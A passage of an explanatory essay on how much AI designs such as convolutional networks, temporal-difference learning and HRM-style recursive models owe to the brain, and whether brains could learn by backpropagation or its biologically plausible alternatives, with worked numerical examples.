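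But Fukushima also made all the cells in a sheet identical except for their position. If one cell detects a vertical edge in the top left corner, every other cell in its sheet detects the same vertical edge somewhere else. In a modern convolutional network, the output at row *r* and column *c* is:

output(*r*, *c*) = Σ *w*(*i*, *j*) × image(*r* + *i*, *c* + *j*)

For a 5 × 5 pixel filter, *i* and *j* run from −2 to 2. The weights *w* do not depend on *r* or *c*, so the network uses the same 25 numbers at every position.

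Hubel and Wiesel's cells did not fit Fukushima's assumption. Their 1959 paper describes some receptive fields with a long narrow centre and wide flanks, others with a large centre and thin flanks, some with unequal flanks and some with only two regions. The fields ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across. Thirty-six cells responded to only one eye, and nine responded to either. Gershman concludes that the research that inspired Fukushima made his assumption biologically doubtful from the start.

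The assumption also made the method practical. Suppose the input is an image of 28 by 28 pixels and the next layer has 28 by 28 units. If every pixel connects to every unit, the layer needs 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. If each unit connects only to a 5 by 5 patch but has its own weights, the layer needs 784 × 25 = 19,600 (with a border of blank pixels to complete the patches at the edge). If all the units share one filter, it needs 25. Local connections, which Hubel and Wiesel had observed, cut the number of weights by a factor of about 31, and sharing, which they had not observed, cuts it by a further factor of 784. Real networks use many filters in each layer, but the proportions stay the same.

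With fewer weights, the network needs fewer training examples. Every patch of every training image helps to set the same 25 weights, and a filter that has learned to detect a stroke in one corner can detect it in the others. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used shared weights in a network that read handwritten digits. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers. They trained it with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how much each weight contributed to the error.

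Gershman points to a 1974 study of monkeys in which Hubel and Wiesel found that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze, which again contradicts identical filters. However, they also found that the area of cortex devoted to each degree of the visual field shrinks at about the same rate. A patch of cortex a few millimetres wide therefore contains much the same machinery wherever it lies, so shared filters might be a crude version of a real regularity, a possibility Gershman doesn't consider. Still, Fukushima did not cite that study, and no known mechanism would copy the strength of one synapse to thousands of distant ones. Cells in different places could at best come to resemble each other because they receive similar input.

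Convolutional networks took something specific from neuroscience, and Gershman agrees that studies of the visual system inspired them. But their success is poor evidence that a network works because it resembles the brain, since one of their most useful features departs from the brain.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning is a method for learning to predict rewards, and many programs that learn by trial and error depend on it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed it at the University of Massachusetts Amherst around 1980. They knew psychology unusually well, including the theory Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, which holds that an animal learns only when an outcome differs from what it expected. The project they worked on had begun as an examination of Harry Klopf's idea that each nerve cell acts as a small pleasure-seeker. Klopf, a researcher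 for the United States Air Force, was speculating and had no recordings to support the idea.

Sutton explained the method in 1988 with a weather forecast. On Monday a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday, and on Tuesday a 75% chance. An ordinary learning program waits until Saturday and compares each day's forecast with the weather. A temporal-difference program raises its forecast for days like Monday as soon as it has Tuesday's forecast, because the later forecast is based on more information and the program can use it in place of the outcome.

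This matters most when the outcome comes late. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson had a program balance a pole on a moving cart. The program received a signal only when the pole fell or the cart ran off the track, perhaps long after the move that caused the failure. To solve such problems in general, researchers had to define exactly what the program should predict (roughly, all the reward still to come) and show that forecasts adjusted towards later forecasts end up correct. These are questions about the problem itself, at Marr's computational level, and a researcher could answer them without studying an animal. Arthur Samuel's draughts-playing program of 1959 had already adjusted its evaluation of a position towards its evaluation of positions a few moves later, but until the 1980s nobody understood well why methods like his worked when they did.

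Gershman compares Sutton and Barto's first major paper on animal learning, from 1981, with a chapter they published in 1990. Both discuss largely the same experiments, but only the second uses temporal-difference learning. He argues that if the experiments had pointed clearly to the algorithm, Sutton and Barto should have found it by 1981. In between, they worked out the structure of the engineering problem, which then improved their account of animal learning.

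An experiment that Ivan Pavlov ran half a century before Sutton and Barto began their work fits this argument. A dog learns that a metronome predicts food. The experimenter then shows it a black square followed by the metronome, without food, and after some repetitions the dog salivates at the square. Rescorla and Wagner's theory wrongly predicts that the dog will learn only that no food follows the square. Temporal-difference learning accounts for the salivation, because the metronome's prediction of food can take the place of food in learning.

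The comparison shows that the experiments were not enough to produce the algorithm, but Sutton and Barto might not have found it without them, because their interest in animals may be why they worked on moment-to-moment prediction at all. Either way, the algorithm draws mostly on the work of psychologists who studied behaviour. Neuroscientists did not connect it with cells that release dopamine until the 1990s, so recordings from those cells cannot have inspired it.

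### The brain as a check

Gershman instead suggests looking for convergence. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find evidence for it in the brain, he considers this a fairly good clue that the algorithm is on the right track, at least if the goal is humanlike intelligence. Evidence from the brain can then help engineers choose between algorithms that perform about equally well. But he says convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for an algorithm to be good, and he warns against reducing the brain to a single score for engineers to maximise.

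His example is randomness. Nerve cells respond somewhat differently each time an animal encounters the same stimulus. Researchers have suggested that this variability helps the brain represent uncertainty or try out new actions. Both suggestions come from engineering, where programs use random numbers for these purposes.

The example also reveals a weakness in the proposal. If neuroscientists take their hypotheses from AI, they will mostly test algorithms that AI researchers have already invented, and so will mostly find evidence for those. Agreement between the fields is then less independent than it looks. It is stronger evidence when an experiment could have favoured a rival algorithm but did not.

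Defenders of brain inspiration can answer that it has to be loose, since no engineer could copy every detail of a brain or would want to. Gershman accepts this, but he thinks it leaves the word "inspiration" with almost no meaning. Somebody has to decide which details to copy, and he thinks nobody can do that without already having a computational theory. I think the neocognitron shows that this is too strict. Fukushima knew only that he wanted a machine that could recognise a shape wherever it appeared, and the arrangement of simple and complex cells gave him a specific way to build one. A hint like this is valuable because it rules out most of the possible designs, even if the engineer later changes it.

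But the looser the inspiration, the less we can learn about brains from a design's success. The Transmitter, for example, describes transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, as strikingly unlike a brain, with no internal dynamics and no ability to tell time. Supporters of brain inspiration mostly look to what engineers have not yet achieved. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* names flexibility and the efficient use of data and energy as areas where engineers could still learn from brains.

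### Removing the borrowed part

An algorithm's history can show where a feature came from, but not whether the feature makes the algorithm work. To test that, researchers can remove or replace the feature and measure what changes, which they call an ablation. Researchers have run an unusually thorough series of ablations on a much-discussed network from 2025.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, described a small network (HRM for short) that they based on three features of the brain: its hierarchy of areas, the different speeds at which those areas work, and the connections that carry signals back. HRM has a fast module L and a slow module H. In the published experiments, L updates its state twice for each update of H:

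L ← *f*(L, H, puzzle), twice

H ← *g*(H, L), once

The network goes through this cycle twice and reads its answer from H. An outer loop then repeats this up to 16 times, with each round starting from the last one's final state. Training updates the weights after every round. Wang and colleagues compared the slow and fast modules to slow and fast brain rhythms, but they note in a footnote that the modules are abstractions and do not correspond to particular frequencies. Both modules are transformers of the same design.

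ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3% with only 27 million weights, while OpenAI's far larger o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and a plain transformer of HRM's size scored 21%. But HRM differed from the plain transformer in having both the two modules and a mechanism for running a variable number of rounds, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

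ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the two modules and the outer loop separately in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. When ARC Prize replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning. The outer loop mattered far more. Going from one round to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training, since a network trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had only one round to answer.

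ARC Prize also found that HRM learned mostly from the example pairs for the same puzzles it was later tested on with new grids. Each test question came with a code number for the puzzle instead of the examples, so HRM could not attempt a puzzle whose number was missing from its training. A person taking the test works out unfamiliar rules during the test itself.

Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and made the fast one twice as deep. On Sudoku, the resulting model did as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. All three authors belong to an MIT research centre devoted to brains, minds and machines, so hostility to brain inspiration probably doesn't explain their conclusion.

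Wang and colleagues also gave a biological reason for HRM's outer loop. They wrote that brain rhythms regulate when learning occurs, and that this inspired them to correct the network after each round. But similar loops already existed in AI, and the analogy does not determine how many rounds to run or what to carry over between them. If every part of a design has a biological rationale, whichever part turns out to work will seem to be evidence that imitating the brain helped.

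Wang and colleagues had separate evidence of a resemblance to brains. They measured how many independent directions each module's activity varied in, using a number that would be 10 for equal variation in ten directions and 1 for variation in only one. After training, it was about 90 for the slow module and 30 for the fast one, a ratio of 3.0. The corresponding ratio between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex is about 2.25. The two modules barely differed in an untrained network, so training produced the difference. But Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence is correlational, and similar ratios could have different causes.

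### Simpler networks without the biology

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) dropped the biological argument and simplified the network. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) uses one small network to update both H and L. She interprets H as the current draft of the answer and L as the working notes, and says this is why having both helps. Her paper won first prize for papers in the 2025 ARC Prize (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

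TRM beat HRM on every benchmark in Jolicoeur-Martineau's comparison. It solved 87.4% of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while HRM solved 55.0%. Using two separate networks, as HRM does, lowered TRM's score to 82.4%. Wang and colleagues had also recommended a training shortcut that sends the error back through only the last step of each module, partly because it was more biologically plausible than sending the error back through the whole sequence. Adding this shortcut to TRM lowered its score to 56.5%.

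One borrowed idea, mixing fast and slow processes, has held up better. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the two states into one, whose components change at many different speeds, and let the network read its answer only from the slower half. Their network, STRM, solved 91.2% of the Sudoku puzzles at the end of training. It solved 81.9% when every component had the same moderate speed, and 55.0% without the averaging that slows the components down. The mixture therefore helps, as Wang and colleagues had proposed. But Glass and colleagues think it helps mainly by keeping the network from memorising its training puzzles, which has little to do with slow planning guiding fast detail.

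| Network | Weights (millions) | Hard Sudoku | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 27 | 0% | 21.0% | 0% |
| HRM | 27 | 55.0% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 5 to 7 | 87.4% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| STRM | Same as TRM | 91.2% | 50.0% | 8.3% |

The ARC-AGI scores in the table are for the public puzzles, which is why HRM scores higher here than on the hidden puzzles. TRM and STRM differ on ARC-AGI-2 by less than one puzzle in 120.

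Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) note in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* that ARC Prize's substitute transformer had as many weights as HRM but did less computation, so even HRM's small advantage may come from the extra computation rather than its hierarchy. They also added a level between the fast and slow ones and found no consistent benefit. But they had so little computing power that none of their networks solved more than a few puzzles, so the result doesn't settle whether an extra level helps.

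### Networks that differ in their feedback

A feature borrowed from the brain might change more than a network's benchmark score. In *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whether networks rely more on visual or auditory input when the two conflict. They built networks with four visual areas and three auditory ones, and varied which connections between areas were feedforward and which were feedback.

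In the cortex, feedforward signals drive a cell, while feedback from higher areas mostly adjusts how strongly it responds. The researchers imitated this by multiplication:

response = input × (1 + feedback), where feedback is never below zero

An input of 0.4 with feedback of 0.5 gives 0.6, but an input of zero gives zero however strong the feedback is. In the "brainlike" network, visual areas drove the auditory areas and received feedback from them. The researchers based this arrangement on the thickness of layers in human cortex. A second network reversed it, and three more assigned the direction of each connection at random. HRM's designers had no comparable control network, one that is equally complex but whose organisation is not taken from the brain.

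The networks had to name an image while a sound played. Sometimes the sound helped to identify an ambiguous image, and sometimes a misleading sound accompanied a clear one. The brainlike network was slow to use helpful sounds but quick to ignore misleading ones. When an ambiguous image came with a sound that did not match it, the brainlike network followed the image from the start of training, while the others did so only later. It also favoured images when the task was to name the sound. People show a similar bias towards vision.

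The researchers then used a more realistic kind of feedback, which can also weakly drive a cell, and added a network without feedback. The network without feedback was about as accurate as the brainlike one, so an ablation that measured only accuracy would have shown no effect of feedback. But its bias toward sight or sound varied with the task and with its random starting weights, while the brainlike network's bias toward sight persisted.

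The editors and reviewers at *eLife* called the study by Tugsbayar and colleagues valuable and its evidence solid, but found only partial support for a general framework that predicts behaviour. The sounds were easier to learn than the images, which may explain why the reversed network did not show an equally steady preference for sound. The idea that visual areas only drive auditory ones is also an extrapolation from anatomy, and the researchers did not compare their networks with recordings from people.

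The experiment therefore shows that the direction of feedback can produce a bias in a network, but not that it produces the bias in people. Tugsbayar and colleagues suggest testing this in musicians who rely more on hearing than most people do. If the researchers are right, signals between the visual and auditory areas of these musicians' brains should flow differently.

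## Could a brain learn the way artificial neural networks do?

Almost every network that researchers compare with a brain, including HRM and its simpler successors, learns by backpropagation. Neuroscientists have doubted since the 1980s that a brain could learn this way. Their reasons concern both the method and the cells that would have to carry it out.

### Artificial units and living cells

An artificial unit adds a constant, called the bias, to the sum of its weighted inputs and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

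output = *f*(Σ weight × input + bias)

Suppose the inputs are 1 and 0.5, the weights are 0.8 and −0.4, and the bias is 0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. A common choice of *f* leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so the output is 0.7.

A nerve cell communicates mostly through brief electrical pulses called spikes. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simple model of how it produces them:

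τ d*V*/d*t* = (*E* − *V*) + *RI*

*V* is the voltage across the cell's membrane, *E* is its resting value, *I* is the input current, *R* is the membrane's resistance, and τ sets how slowly the charge leaks away. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model cell fires a spike and *V* drops back to *E*. If the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −50 and τ is 20 milliseconds, a steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 30 millivolts brings it to the threshold in 20 × ln(30/10), or about 22 milliseconds. The cell therefore fires about 45 times a second. A current that would raise the voltage by 40 millivolts makes the cell fire about 72 times a second, and one that would raise it by 15 never makes it fire.

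Above the threshold, more input produces more spikes, much as it increases the artificial unit's output. In *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, Akrout, Wilson and colleagues (2019) suggest reading that output as a firing rate. Read this way, the artificial unit is a crude summary of a neuron, but the integrate-and-fire model is already crude.

An artificial neuron has no dendrites, the branches on which a biological neuron receives most of its inputs and which can amplify signals on their own. In October 2026 Xu Ninglong's team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences published a study of mice that judged whether a tone was high or low and chose left or right for a drink of water. The boundary between high and low moved without warning, so the same tone could call for the opposite choice, and the mice had to work out the current rule from their rewards. The researchers recorded from the upper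 dendrites and the body of the same cells in the auditory cortex. According to 郑 (2026), in *为AI发展带来新启示，我国科学家破解大脑决策“微观密码”*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper, the dendrites mainly carried information about the rule and the cell bodies mainly carried information about the sound. When the team suppressed the dendrites, the choice signals in the cell bodies weakened.

Xinhua's *Chinese team reveals how brain neurons support flexible decision-making* (2026) contrasts this with the older view of a neuron as a point that sums its inputs. One artificial unit is clearly a poor model of such a cell, but a group of units might do better. In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London found that a network of five to eight layers could reproduce the responses of one detailed simulated cortical neuron.

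The integrate-and-fire model also leaves out the variety of cells. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, describes three main classes of inhibitory neuron in the cortex. The first acts near the cell body and controls when a neuron fires. The second acts on the dendrites. The third inhibits the second, which frees the dendrites to respond and their synapses to change. Chemicals called neuromodulators, such as acetylcholine, influence when this happens. Timing also matters, because real neurons fire in bursts as well as single spikes, and a burst can change a synapse more than isolated spikes do.

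Some of these omissions may not affect what a network can learn. Most neurons either excite all their targets or inhibit all of them, a pattern known as Dale's principle, while an artificial unit can have both positive and negative weights. But Etter notes that networks that obey Dale's principle can learn as efficiently as ordinary ones, as long as inhibition keeps the excitatory signals in a suitable range.

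### Memory, energy and learning during use

A conventional computer keeps a network's weights in memory and moves them to a processor to be multiplied by the inputs. In a brain, the synapse both stores the strength of a connection and applies it. Engineers have imitated this with memristors, electronic components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them, but memristors vary from one to the next and wear out.

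Moving numbers around during training takes energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 3.5 megawatt-hours over twenty years. According to Etter, training the largest language models takes megawatts for weeks or months. Even one megawatt for thirty days is 720 megawatt-hours, about 200 times what the brain uses in twenty years. The comparison is a little unfair, since millions of people can use one trained model, and a baby's brain starts with structure that evolution provided. The comparison also reflects the hardware more than the learning procedure, because the same network would use less energy on a more efficient chip.

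The difference in when learning happens may matter more. Engineers usually train a network and then fix its weights before anyone uses it. If they later train it on something new, it tends to lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Animals learn while they act, and perhaps also during sleep, when their neurons replay patterns from waking life. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a computer model in which dendrites and inhibitory neurons control where synapses can change, so that new learning leaves older memories intact. The model does not establish whether real circuits protect memories this way.

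### Backpropagation with two weights

A network with only two weights is enough to show how backpropagation works. The input is 1, the first weight *w*1 is 0.5 and the second weight *w*2 is 2. For simplicity, the units have no bias and *f* returns its input unchanged.

hidden activity = *w*1 × input = 0.5

output = *w*2 × hidden activity = 1

The target is 2, so the error (output minus target) is −1. Training tries to reduce half the square of this error. The gradient for a weight is the rate at which that quantity changes as the weight increases:

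gradient for *w*2 = error × hidden activity = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

gradient for *w*1 = error × *w*2 × input = −1 × 2 × 1 = −2

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error. The program moves each weight a small step against its gradient. With a step size of 0.1, *w*1 becomes 0.7 and *w*2 becomes 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435. In a deeper network, the program carries the error back through the layers, multiplying it by the weights at each layer.

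The *w*2 in the second gradient is a problem for a brain. If *w*1 is a synapse on the hidden cell, then *w*2 is a different synapse, on the output cell, and no known mechanism would make the strength of the second available at the first. Stephen Grossberg described this difficulty in 1987 and named it the weight transport problem. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick objected that backpropagation seems to require information to travel rapidly backwards along the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. Chemical signals do travel backwards along axons, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, point out that they are orders of magnitude too slow. A separate set of fibres could carry the error back instead, but their synapses would need the same strengths as the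 forward ones.

Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, regard another objection as equally serious. In backpropagation, error signals change the weights without affecting the units' activity, whereas known feedback in the brain does affect activity. Backpropagation also separates the forward pass from the backward one. In the example, the gradient for *w*2 uses the hidden activity of 0.5, which the network has to store until the error arrives. A brain still receiving new input would overwrite it. Finally, backpropagation needs a target. An animal can predict what it is about to see or hear, use what it then sees or hears as the target, and learn from the difference.

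### Sending the error through other weights

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the feedback weights do not have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends the error back through fixed random weights. Replacing *w*2 in the second gradient with a fixed 0.7 gives −1 × 0.7 × 1 = −0.7. The correct value is −2, so the step is too small, but it has the right sign and *w*1 still rises. In a larger network, the teaching signal has to point, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would send.

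A random feedback weight could just as well be −0.7, which would push *w*1 the wrong way. With small steps, the output then gets worse for a while, falling to about −1.5. But by then *w*1 is negative, so the ordinary rule for *w*2 pushes *w*2 down until it also becomes negative, like the feedback weight. After that the output climbs to 2, with *w*1 at about −2.1 and *w*2 at about −0.96. The forward weight has aligned with the feedback weight, which explains the method's name. A synapse that obeyed Dale's principle could not change sign like this, so a brain would need either the right signs from the start or a more complicated circuit.

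Feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of the test images of handwritten digits, while backpropagation misclassified 2.4%. It did much worse on ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories used for the 2012 contest. In Akrout and colleagues' experiments, its first guess was wrong for 97.4% of the photographs, compared with 30.1% for backpropagation in the same network.

A learning rule's failure on a machine learning benchmark may be weak evidence about brains, which have help from evolution and from several kinds of synaptic change. Bartunov and colleagues accept this possibility, but they argue that a theory of how people learn should include a rule powerful enough for hard tasks, because people learn many tasks that evolution did not prepare them for. That seems reasonable, though it makes poor performance a reason to doubt a rule rather than a refutation of it.

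Later methods let the feedback weights learn. In Akrout and colleagues' "weight mirror", the forward cells sometimes fire at random while the feedback cells copy their activity. If the hidden cell's activity is +1, the output is +2, and if it is −1, the output is −2. Either way, their product is 2. A feedback synapse that changes in proportion to this product, and slowly decays so that it does not grow forever, becomes proportional to *w*2 without direct access to it. The change depends only on the activity of the two cells the synapse connects, so this is a form of Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb. The weight mirror's error on ImageNet was 30.2%, practically the same as backpropagation's.

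Other researchers have proposed rules that use the timing of spikes to align the weights, including Guerguiev, Kording and Richards in *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019) and Ahmad, Ambrogioni and van Gerven in *Overcoming the Weight Transport Problem via Spike-Timing-Dependent Weight Inference* (2020). The University of Bern's *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026) describes a more recent rule. If the connection from cell A to cell B is stronger than the one from B to A, A makes B fire more often than B makes A fire, and each synapse can detect and correct that imbalance. The rule worked much better than leaving the connections unmatched, but backpropagation was still more accurate.

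Weight transport is therefore no longer a good reason to think a brain cannot do something like backpropagation. But the tests used artificial networks. Although many brain areas connect in both directions, anatomists have not found the precise matching of strengths that backpropagation requires. The weight mirror would also need periods of random firing, perhaps during sleep, in which feedback cells accurately copy the firing of forward cells.

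A network can also avoid the problem by learning most of its weights without an error signal. Nimmo and Mondragón (2025), in *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained the early layers of a small network with Hebbian rules and competition between units. The network correctly labelled 75.2% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, the same score it reached when backpropagation trained every layer. The final classifying layer still learned from errors, but a single layer can do that without weight transport. The network was shallow and the score is low by current standards, so the match may not hold in larger networks.

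### Predictive coding

In predictive coding networks, each layer's activity predicts the activity of the next layer, and separate error cells signal the difference between predicted and actual activity. Training moves the output toward the correct answer, and activity throughout the network shifts until the sum of the squared differences is as small as possible. Each connection's weight then changes according to the activity and error at its two ends.

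In the two-weight example, suppose the output stays fixed at the target of 2. The hidden activity *h* shifts to minimise:

½(*h* − 0.5)² + ½(2 − 2*h*)²

The minimum is at *h* = 0.9. The hidden cell is now 0.4 above what the input predicts, and the output is 0.2 above what the hidden cell predicts. The weight *w*1 increases in proportion to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, and *w*2 in proportion to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

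| Learning rule | Change in *w*1 | Change in *w*2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | +2 | +0.5 |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weight 0.7 | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Predictive coding, output fixed at target | +0.4 | +0.18 |

(All changes are before multiplying by the step size.)

All three rules raise both weights, but in different proportions. Predictive coding doesn't fully avoid weight transport, because the signal that raises *h* is the output error multiplied by *w*2. But the forward and feedback connections join the same pair of cells, so the same product of activity and error could adjust both connections.

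Until recently, predictive coding worked only in fairly small networks. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) identifies very deep networks and large datasets such as ImageNet as the main challenge, and language models as further off. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) reports that networks with more than seven layers reached accuracy comparable to backpropagation's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

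In June 2026, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier scaled the method up to full-size ImageNet in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*. Their ten-layer network's five best guesses missed the correct label for 13.23% of the test photographs, compared with 12.2% for the same network trained by backpropagation. They nudged the output gently towards the target instead of fixing it there. Their best version compares the network's activity after a nudge towards the right answer with its activity after a nudge away from it, which is hard to justify as a description of the brain. A version that needs only one nudge, in a random direction, was also competitive.

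This largely resolves the objection that predictive coding cannot handle hard tasks, at least for images. The objection about time remains, because the network still has to settle before it can learn from each example. Bartunov and colleagues suspected that settling of any kind would be too slow for a brain that must act in real time.

Some cortical cells signal mismatches. In 2012 Georg Keller, Tobias Bonhoeffer and Mark Hübener had mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly stopped the scenery while the mice kept running. Some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly to the interruption. This fits predictive coding, but the recordings do not show that mismatch signals determine which synapses change. The cells may signal surprise to direct the animal's attention, for example.

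### Changing activity before changing weights

In the example, the hidden activity moved from 0.5 to 0.9 before either weight changed. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that this order is the key to how brains learn. In prospective configuration, as they call it, the network first settles into the activity it should have after learning, then changes its weights to make that activity permanent. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the new activity follows.

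Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose one hidden cell links sight to both expectations, and all the weights and the starting activity are 1. Backpropagation weakens the connection from sight to the hidden cell, so next time the bear will also expect a weaker smell of salmon, although that prediction was right. In prospective configuration, the hidden activity first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the value predicted from sight and what the bear hears and smells. The predicted smell is now too weak by 1/3, so the network strengthens the connection to smell, which makes up for most of the drop in that prediction.

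Song and colleagues found that this method reduced interference between old and new learning. With it, a 15-layer network learned to classify images faster than with backpropagation. The method also had an advantage when the network had to learn from one example at a time, as animals do. They also reported that the method, unlike backpropagation, reproduced results from experiments on people and rats, including studies of movement and fear.

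Those fits used behaviour and neural activity that other researchers had already recorded. Rewards cause rapid changes across several cortical areas, as the theory predicts, but many other theories would predict this too. A more direct test would be to record the same cells throughout learning and check whether their activity shifts to the pattern it has after learning before the synapses change.

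This theory is also in some tension with the ImageNet result. As Kerjan and colleagues' nudges get smaller, predictive coding gets closer to backpropagation, and Song and colleagues regard such tiny nudges as unnatural. The form of predictive coding that has performed best on a large task may therefore have less of the property that Song and colleagues think makes predictive coding a good theory of how animals learn.

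### Teaching signals in dendrites

A neuron's dendrites could help keep errors separate from ordinary signals. Many neurons in the cortex have a pyramid-shaped body, with one set of dendrites near it and another reaching up towards the brain's surface. In several models, the lower dendrites receive the input and the upper ones receive feedback that guides how the cell changes. An early model, in *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* (2017), compared activity in the upper dendrites before and after a teaching signal, so it still needed separate phases. In *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025), the error is the excitation from higher areas minus the inhibition from nearby cells. The cell should become more active if the excitation is greater and less active if the inhibition is greater. The model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’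 realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) uses separate error neurons and learns continuously, without phases.

These models are closer to cortical anatomy than the others, but they have achieved less on large tasks. According to Etter, networks of hundreds of neurons have learned to read handwritten digits using a related method, in which bursts of spikes serve as teaching signals. Recognizing digits is a much easier test than ImageNet.

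The evidence from animals is stronger for this proposal than for the others. Researchers have known for some time that dendrites can receive error signals. *Cerebellar involvement in an evidence-accumulation decision-making task* (2018) reports recordings from the dendrites of Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex. In 82% of these dendrites, average activity was higher after an error than after a reward. But the signal rose after both left and right choices, so it could indicate that an error had occurred but not how the cell should change.

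MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) describes how Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues connected eight to ten neurons in each mouse's cortex to a visual display. The mice earned a sugary reward when some of these cells became more active and others less, and within a week they had learned to do this. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from the cells' dendrites and bodies, and found that the two groups of cells received opposite signals in their dendrites. When the researchers interfered with the dendrites to block these signals, the mice failed to learn.

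The researchers had in effect chosen *w*2 themselves, making it positive for one group of cells and negative for the other. The signals in the cells' dendrites had the same signs as *w*2, so the mouse's brain had somehow learned whether each cell increased or decreased the reward. That is hard to explain if all the cells receive only the same broadcast signal, such as a release of dopamine.

The experiment is still not evidence for backpropagation in particular, because feedback alignment, predictive coding and prospective configuration also send each cell its own signal. The chosen cells controlled the display directly, so the experiment did not test whether teaching signals pass back through several layers of neurons. Blocking the dendrites may also have done more than remove a teaching signal, since Xu's team found that suppressing dendrites weakened choice signals in mice that had already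 learned their task.

Other findings suggest that some learning in the brain works differently. In the hippocampus, a long-lasting electrical event in a cell's dendrites can strengthen inputs active seconds before or after it, and a cell can start to respond to a particular place after a single visit. Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) contrasts this with the older rule that neurons must fire together to wire together. Feedback from the cortex appears to help direct these changes, so they may also depend on teaching signals. But a network trained by backpropagation usually learns in thousands of small steps, and there is no reason to expect a rule that can work in one trial to produce the same course of learning.

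### What an implausible learning rule rules out

If a brain cannot carry out exact backpropagation, a network trained that way is not a literal model of how an animal learns. The errors it makes halfway through training, the number of examples it needs and what it forgets are poor guides to a child's development, unless researchers show separately that they match what happens in children.

A finished network's weights contain no record of the rule that produced them. If one continues the two-weight example in small steps until the output is 2, backpropagation ends with *w*1 at about 0.93 and *w*2 at about 2.15. Feedback alignment with a feedback weight of 0.7 ends at about 0.85 and 2.34. The two networks give the same answer and have similar hidden activity, although only backpropagation requires weight transport. With a feedback weight of −0.7, however, feedback alignment ends with hidden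 activity of about −2.1. Researchers therefore have to examine trained networks to find out whether they are similar inside, because knowing which rules trained them is not enough.

*Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* (2019) makes a similar distinction, describing the layered design of these networks as consistent with models of neural computation and their training as the main difficulty. A defender can add that a brain's circuits come partly from evolution and development, and that backpropagation may be a convenient substitute for evolution, development and learning combined. That is a fair defence of a model of the adult brain, as long as nobody also uses the model to explain how that brain came about. A plausible learning rule does not by itself make the finished network brainlike. Kerjan and colleagues' network learns by a rule from neuroscience, but it is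 still convolutional, applying identical filters across the image, and its units have no dendrites.

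## Can recording and damaging a system's parts reveal how it computes?

Neuroscientists study how the brain computes largely by recording from its parts and observing what goes wrong when some of them stop working. The reliability of these methods is hard to judge because nobody fully knows how any brain computes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried them on a microprocessor, which engineers understand completely.

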